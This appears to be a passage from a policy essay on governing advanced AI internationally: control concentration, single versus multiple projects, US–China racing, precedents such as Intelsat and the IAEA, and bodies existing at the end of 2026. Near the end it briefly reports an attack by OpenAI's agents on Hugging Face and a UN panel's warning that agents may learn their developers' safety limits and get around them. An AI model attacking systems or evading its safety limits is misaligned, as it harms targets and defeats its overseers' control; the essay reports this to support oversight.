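| Americans only | 0.96 | 100% |
| The nine founders, with 52 points for the United States and 15 for the others | 0.94 | 77.6% |
| The nine founders, with 52 points for the United States and 48 for the others | 0.913 | 52% |
| The nine founders, with 49 points for the United States and 51 for the others | 0.911 | 49% |
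| The nine founders with 52 and 15 points, and everyone else in the world with 10 | 0.80 | 67.5% |

When the American share falls from 52 to 49 per cent, the United States can no longer decide ordinary matters alone. That could be the most important change in the project's history, but it lowers the Gini coefficient by only about 0.003.

In the last row, the founders give 10 points of equity to the rest of the world, and people there share it equally. The United States still has more than two thirds of the votes, even though the index drops to 0.80, which looks much fairer than world share ownership. Billions of people would have a small income from the project but no influence over it, because the United States could make even major decisions without any other country's votes.

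The Gini coefficient also doesn't depend on who the owners are. If 4.2 per cent of the people in every country owned equal stakes in a project and nobody else owned anything, the coefficient would be 0.96, the same as for the American project. But the owners would live under nearly 200 governments, so no president could give orders to all of them.

The index is still useful for comparing how arrangements divide profits. For control, it would be better to count the fewest governments that can take a particular decision together. In MacAskill's coalition, one government can take ordinary decisions alone, but major decisions need six if the treaty includes his requirement that two thirds of the founders agree. Under the halt, the Executive Council needs two governments to change a limit permanently. This count leaves out the possibility that a government breaks the rules and sends in soldiers,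 so the first table has a separate column for seizure.

### One project or several

A single project looks like a bad idea if judged only on how it concentrates control, but its supporters argue that it would make advanced AI less likely to cause a catastrophe. Supporters and opponents disagree about whether concentrated control or the risk of catastrophe would be easier to manage. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a 2026 analysis of ways AI could cause civilisational collapse, argues that neither concentrated nor widespread access is automatically safe, and that much depends on whether people can contest decisions and hold the decision-makers to account.

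The best argument for a single project is that it could slow down without losing its lead. Suppose two American companies are one month apart, and the best Chinese developer is nine months behind the leader. If the leader finds a worrying flaw in its model, it can stop for only a month before the other American company catches up. If the two companies merged, they could stop for nine months before the Chinese developer caught up.

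In his note for Forethought, MacAskill writes that being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable during an intelligence explosion. To get further ahead, the project he proposes would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times as large as would otherwise happen. This would bring AGI sooner, which he would gladly accept in exchange for more control over its development.

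A regulator could also secure those nine months by ordering both American companies to pause together. A merger might prompt China to combine its own developers and work faster. If that cut the gap to four months, the merged project would have less time to pause than two well-regulated companies would, though more than two companies that ignored each other's safety. The argument for merging therefore depends on regulators being unable to restrain several companies at once. National regulators may be able to restrain companies at home, but they would find it much harder if the leading companies were in different countries.

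A project's political purpose could also keep it from using its lead to pause. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. The head of such a programme would find it awkward to tell Congress that work should stop for six months. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore recommends that a national project keep the option of abandoning the race if it finds strong evidence that it cannot build AGI safely.

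### Whether one project could end the race

Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers of a race between the United States and China. The country that starts the race might lose it, fear of a rival's lead might cause a war, and haste might lead to AI that nobody can control. A joint project could reduce all three. Sastry and colleagues suggest that rivals could build trust by increasing their investments in steps, each waiting for the other. The more chips and money China put into the joint project, the less likely it would be to have a secret one of the same size. Either side could withhold its next investment if it became worried.

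A project without China would not end the race in this way, because setting up one large project does not stop others from competing. Bostrom points out that despite Intelsat, the Soviet Union and other socialist countries built a competing satellite system, Intersputnik, and several other countries launched national or regional satellites. To end the race, an AI project would also need a ban on rivals. Bostrom doubts that the United States and China would accept one now. He notes that if circumstances changed enough for them to do so, they might also accept a single company with shareholders from both countries.

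Merging American companies into a national project to beat China could provoke China into a race. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they urge the United States to avoid provoking it. But if China is already racing in secret, keeping American companies separate would do little to calm it.

### Whether one project would be safer from thieves

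A single project could spend more on security than any one company, and the government would have only one set of systems to protect. Sastry and colleagues argue similarly that each extra developer may have to pay separately for expensive safety precautions. They also give the counterargument that separate teams can try different approaches and learn from one another.

Suppose each of three companies has a 10 per cent chance of having its model weights stolen in a given year, and that the thefts are independent. The chance of at least one theft is then about 27 per cent. Merging the companies into a single project would cut this to 10 per cent if the project faced the same risk as each company did. But the project would be a more valuable target than any of the three, and foreign intelligence services would probably try harder and sooner to steal its weights. If this raised its risk above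 27 per cent, the merger would have made theft more likely.

A thief who broke into the project would get the best model, while a thief who broke into one of the three companies might get only the second-best, so it is unclear whether merging would reduce the danger. A government could also require strict security at several companies and help pay for it, which would weaken the security argument for a merger. Belfield nevertheless ranks a national project above private ones for security, because a state can impose stricter rules on staff, buildings and networks.

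### Whether one project could resist capture

The strongest objection to a single project is that a small group would need to capture only one organisation to control advanced AI. Sastry and colleagues warn that, in the worst case, centralising AI could help an oppressive or illegitimate government to monopolise it. Of his three options, Belfield ranks a national project first for security but last for resistance to misuse. These rankings are consistent because secrecy that protects a project from spies can also hide it from legislators. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project while it was under way. Harry Truman, then vice-president, learned of it only after Roosevelt's death.

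With no competitors, a single project could also keep its best models to itself. It would probably work more closely with the government than several companies could, if only because a president has limited time and could supervise one project more easily than five.

Supporters of centralising reply that the government could design the project with checks. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralise AI, but she proposes several checks for a national project. A board of technical experts would have legal power from Congress to approve or refuse new training runs. Engineers as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause. Employees with safety concerns could stay anonymous by having a representative argue their case.

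The project could also limit itself to training and testing models, and let many companies adapt them and sell access. That would restore some competition, because a hospital unhappy with one company could switch to another. The project would still decide which models the companies received.

These checks would be useful, but they depend on the government keeping its own rules. A president who controlled the project could ignore the board in an emergency or press Congress to weaken it. Competition is more robust because a company has to keep selling good products to survive. A government can also end competition by forcing companies to merge, but this would be conspicuous, and the companies would probably fight it in court.

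MacAskill prefers a coalition to a national project mainly because partner governments could restrain the leading country. But in his note for Forethought, he lists concentration of power, abuse of power and slower innovation among the disadvantages of a coalition compared with regulated companies. He supports the coalition only tentatively.

### What would settle the question

Much of the disagreement comes from facts that nobody yet knows, such as the size of the American lead. A long lead makes a pause possible, but with a lead of a few weeks even a single project would have to keep racing. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than missiles or aircraft, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. A government might think it was nine months ahead when it was only two, and pause for too long. Spies could also wipe out a lead without the leader noticing.

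The case for a single project depends partly on how fast AI improves. If progress is slow, competitors have time to catch up with a project that somebody has captured, and regulators have time to respond to new dangers, so a single project offers little to justify the risk. If progress is very fast, being able to pause becomes more valuable, but so does control of the project, since whoever captured it might soon be too powerful to remove. Fast progress would therefore give people who mainly fear losing control of AI more reason to want a single project, and people who mainly fear a dictatorship more reason to oppose it.

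Rising costs alone probably won't leave only one developer, though some people think they will and that the debate is therefore pointless. Suppose it costs a company $200 billion to develop AGI and the market for it is worth $500 billion. Two companies that split the market equally would each take in $250 billion and still make a profit. Costs could easily reduce the number of developers to two or three, but reducing it to one would probably take a government decision or one company pulling far ahead.

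Governments do not have to decide now whether to create a single project, and it is easier to merge companies later than to break up a project that is years ahead. That is a good reason to begin with several developers, common safety rules and strong security at each. But waiting has a drawback if MacAskill is right about the benefits of a large lead. He points out in the note for Forethought that if the largest training run costs $1 trillion by the end of the decade, funding one ten times as large might be politically very hard. By the time governments knew whether they needed a single project, they might no longer be able to fund one that could get far enough ahead to slow down.

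## Why would powerful states join?

A joint project to build AGI could hardly start without the United States, which has the leading companies, and an agreement to limit AI would achieve little without China as well. Both countries can refuse to take part. In a speech at the UN on 22 September 2026, President Trump spoke out against what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). An international body would therefore have to offer both governments something they want more than freedom of action, or confront them with something worse than losing it.

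### What the United States would gain

In his note for Forethought, MacAskill lists several ways the United States would benefit from the project he proposes. Partners would pay part of the cost. Foreign researchers might be more willing to help, since many could be nervous about making one country wholly dominant. The best American researchers might also prefer an international project to one run by the US government alone, and accept its strict security rules more readily. Partner governments could give the project priority for chips, help ASML and the Taiwanese chip-maker TSMC expand, and stop sales to countries that broke the rules.

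They would also be a check on anyone who tried to take over the project. Most Americans would benefit from that, but the president who had to sign the treaty might not welcome it, because the check would apply to him too.

Sharing the cost is a weaker reason than it seems, because the partners would share the income too. Suppose the project costs C and earns R. Alone, the United States would make R − C. With 52 per cent of the equity, it would make

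0.52 × (R − C)

If the project cost $1 trillion and earned $3 trillion, the United States would make $2 trillion alone and $1.04 trillion with partners. The partners would have to raise the expected profit by about 92 per cent to leave the United States no worse off, and by more once the project had given away equity to countries in good standing. Partners would still be useful if Congress refused to risk $1 trillion on a project that might fail.

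MacAskill thinks cost-sharing would matter most if American leaders expected AI to be about as important as electricity or the internet. If they expected an intelligence explosion, they would pay far more to get AGI, and frightened allies might take more extreme steps to get a share. He thinks the second case makes an agreement more likely, but that the first is more likely to occur.

### What its allies could threaten

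Allies could also put pressure on the United States. MacAskill suggests that they could withhold chip-making equipment or sell it to China, forbid their citizens to work on American AI projects, close their markets to American AI, or start their own AGI programme. He adds that some countries could threaten cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. He admits that governments would not consider most of this today, but argues that they might if they thought AGI was close and feared losing all their power. He also thinks mild threats could be enough, because his plan asks the United States to give up little.

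No allied government has publicly made any of these threats to get a share in American AI, but governments have used similar measures for other purposes. At American urging, the Netherlands does not let ASML sell its most advanced chip-making machines to China. In 2019 Japan tightened controls on three chip-making chemicals sold to South Korea, another American ally, during a dispute over wartime forced labour. In 2022 the United States barred its citizens and residents from helping to make advanced chips in China unless they had a licence. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority made OpenAI suspend ChatGPT there for about a month over privacy concerns.

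The United States has also withheld AI from an ally. Until 11 October 2026 the Trump administration blocked American companies from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models for safety tests, as CNA reported.

Allied threats would be more credible if the allies acted together. MacAskill wants them to form a coalition before they approach Washington, but there is little sign of one. Of the eight smaller founders in his plan, Australia, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands signed the September call for a UN-backed institution, but Britain and Japan had not signed when it was published, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施*. The European laboratory EFAI might grow into a rival programme, but the 11,400 processors its founders are considering would be too few to threaten an American company.

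Timing is also a problem. Forethought's study of Intelsat notes that the United States could stop depending on allied chip-makers once it owned enough chips to develop AGI. The allies would therefore have the most leverage early, when American leaders still saw little reason to make concessions. By the time those leaders believed that AGI was near, the United States might already have enough chips in its own data centres.

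### Why the United States chose Intelsat

Threats played almost no part in the founding of Intelsat. European governments considered threatening to build a rival satellite system, but realised they lacked the technology. The United States could have built a system alone, but in 1961 it announced a shared global one, without consulting its partners or working out how to run it. COMSAT, the American company that managed Intelsat, easily raised $200 million from investors, who wanted to buy more shares than it was selling.

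Forethought's history traces the decision mainly to the Cold War. In April 1961 the Soviet Union put the first man in space, and two days later President Kennedy asked his aides how America could win the space race. America already led in communications satellites. A network that reached poor countries would spread American television and ideas, and might help keep those countries from becoming communist.

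The telephone company AT&T had its own plan, which would probably have produced an international system sooner. But its satellites would have orbited at medium altitude and needed expensive ground stations, and most of its traffic was between the United States and Europe, so it had little reason to serve poor countries. The Pentagon also preferred satellites that stay above one spot on the ground, because simple and perhaps portable stations could use them, and planned to send everything except classified messages over the civilian network.

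The United States also needed foreign consent. An international body allocated the radio frequencies, with one vote per country, and other governments had to build ground stations or let Americans build them.

AI companies don't need such permission to sell their models abroad, because their customers already have the internet. That removes one of the reasons for Intelsat, although American AI depends on Dutch and Taiwanese factories in a way that American satellites never depended on allies. The contest for influence in poorer countries has a closer parallel today, since China is offering them AI training and a seat in a new organisation. Kennedy responded to a similar contest by sharing a technology, while Trump has so far promised to keep America's lead.

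### How long it takes to found a body

The table compares how long three earlier bodies took to do their first real work.

| Body | First proposal | States sign | First real work | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat | May 1961 | August 1964 | First satellite, April 1965 | Almost 4 years |
| CERN | December 1949 | July 1953 | First accelerator, August 1957 | Almost 8 years |
| IAEA | December 1953 | October 1956 | First inspection, 1962 | More than 8 years |

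If a government made a serious proposal for an AI body in January 2027, the body would start work in December 2030 at Intelsat's pace, in September 2034 at CERN's, and in about 2035 at the IAEA's.

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by decades, and whether an international body could be founded in time depends on which is right. Forethought's study, published in March 2025, considers AGI arriving within five years. In that case, a body founded even at Intelsat's pace would be about nine months too late. If AGI arrived in the 2040s, a body founded at any of the three paces would be ready in time.

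Some of the delay is avoidable. COMSAT ordered Intelsat's first satellite before governments signed the agreement, and an AGI project could likewise hire a company that already had engineers and data centres. The negotiations would then take the longest. Intelsat's took two years after Congress created COMSAT. Forethought attributes that speed to the small number of parties, the American wish for a quick victory, and the decision to postpone the hardest questions. An inspectorate could save less time this way, because states have to agree on what its inspectors may see.

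According to *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* (Gokce, 2026), China's new organisation went from proposal to signature in a year. States can sign quickly when an organisation requires little of them.

### What China wants

China has supported international AI governance for longer and more openly than the Trump administration has. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, backs talks within the UN about an international AI institution. It also opposes forming exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development and using technological monopolies to disrupt supply chains. It calls on governments, especially those of major powers, to be prudent about military AI, but does not call on them to give it up.

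Xi presented the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization as an answer to the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Its founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos. The founding agreement promises wide consultation and shared benefits. Xinhua reports the organization's aims as cooperation and governance, and does not mention inspecting data centres or limiting training.

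In July Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars. He also objected to stretching the idea of national security in AI and to putting one country's security above that of others, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). He appears to have meant American export controls.

China would therefore have good reason to reject a coalition that wrote its rules first and invited China later. It might accept limits on its AI in return for advanced chips, which is roughly what Belfield's chip agreement offers. But American chip policy changes so often that China could hardly rely on a promise to supply them. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that on 16 November the US Commerce Department announced licences for chip shipments to five countries, to stop Chinese companies from using data centres there.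 In an interview the same week, Trump suggested he could let China buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

The two governments share an interest in not losing control of AI. At their November meeting in Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that they should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This shared interest could support an agreement on safety even if neither side trusted the other with its models.

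### Europe and the states in between

The EU wants international cooperation but also has its own law, the AI Act, to defend. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, signed the September call. In October Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. The Act gives the EU some influence over American companies, because they have to obey it to sell in Europe. But it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it isn't a model for controlling military AI.

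The September call asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI reached certain levels of ability. It also asked companies to accept mandatory tests and independent evaluation. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his country wanted to use AI but could not guard against its risks alone, because they cross borders. For poorer countries, access to AI matters as much as safety, and the signatories said that stricter oversight should not widen the gap in who benefits from it.

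These states have little to bargain with besides their numbers. Singapore signed the September call and Indonesia helped to found the Chinese-led organisation. In November the United States put both on its list of countries that need chip licences, along with Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil. These states would be in a stronger position if they had something the leading powers need. Several of these countries have sites and electricity for data centres, but American companies are exempt from the November rule and can keep building there.

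### What exists at the end of 2026

| Arrangement | Who takes part | What it does | Power over AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Reports on AI's risks and opportunities | None |
| UN Global Dialogue | UN member states | Discusses AI governance | None |
| Network of AI institutes | Founded by nine countries and the EU | Compares ways of testing models | None of its own |
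| US–China dialogue | Two governments | Exchanges views and reports incidents | None announced |
| White House accord | The US government and six companies | Records voluntary safety promises | No formal enforcement |
| Chinese-led cooperation organisation | 29 founding states | Promotes cooperation and governance | None announced |

The General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue in 2025 and limited both to non-military AI. It approved the panel's members in February 2026 over American objections. The dialogue first met in Geneva in July. In September the panel reported on the attack that OpenAI's agents had carried out against the AI company Hugging Face. According to Lianhe Zaobao, the panel warned that agents may become able to understand their developers' safety limits and get around them. It made a non-binding recommendation to use several layers of protection, as in aviation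 and nuclear power, including records of what agents do and a way to cut them off.

The network of institutes does more technical work, but its members can test an unreleased model only if the developer provides it. The developer's government can also block access, as the American government did with the British institute.

The dialogue between the United States and China is newer and may matter more, though it doesn't let either country inspect the other. The White House said in September that the two countries would exchange views on "super intelligence" by November and set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) also quotes the Chinese text, which is much the same but uses the term "AI". In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing models before release, according to The Straits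 Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The Cold War hotline is an encouraging precedent in some ways. In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set it up, and that August they banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. But they did not limit the number of their long-range missiles until 1972.

Scientists have asked for stronger measures. In the October letter on containment standards, signatories from 34 countries asked that models with advanced hacking abilities at first have no connection to outside networks. They also want the new body to keep a register of serious incidents and eventually publish it. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who did not sign, thinks the recent incidents mainly show poor engineering.

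Canada has proposed a "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. On 3 December, days after an attack on Canadian government systems, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the need for the board had become more urgent. He did not say whether other countries had agreed to set it up, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026).

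### The gradual route

The model for Canada's proposal is the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system. The G20 governments set it up in April 2009, during a financial crisis, by enlarging an existing forum. Its recommendations are not binding, but governments have put many of them into national law. Both the United States and China are members. An AI body could start the same way, without a treaty, and gain influence as governments came to rely on its tests.

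Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested another gradual route in July 2026. The United States would first create its own standards body, which could later become international. Americans would write the first rules, which might appeal to Washington but would probably lead China to object.

States could also begin with narrow agreements. At a UN Security Council meeting in September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with measures every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Governments would give up little by agreeing to such measures, and could use them to practise checking whether other governments keep their promises.

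However, international bodies that grow gradually have a poor record of gaining authority over armed forces. The treaty behind the International Civil Aviation Organization has excluded military aircraft since 1944. The IAEA's inspectors have gained wider authority over the decades, but the five recognised nuclear powers still keep their weapons programmes outside it. European states began to pool coal and steel in 1951 and later shared a market, courts and, in most cases, a currency. Their plan for a common army failed in the French parliament in 1954, and each member still commands its own forces.

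The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best exception. It took effect in 1997, and by 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles under international inspection. Governments wrote power over armies into the treaty from the start, rather than letting it develop gradually. Many generals had also come to think chemical weapons were of limited use, whereas AI is becoming more useful to armies every year.

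Fewer governments would sign an AI body's first treaty if it covered armed forces. If the treaty left them out, governments would have to persuade generals to accept inspection later, when the generals would have more to lose. A serious accident might change their minds. MacAskill drafted his treaty partly for such a moment, when political opinion shifts suddenly and leaders need a plan already thought through.
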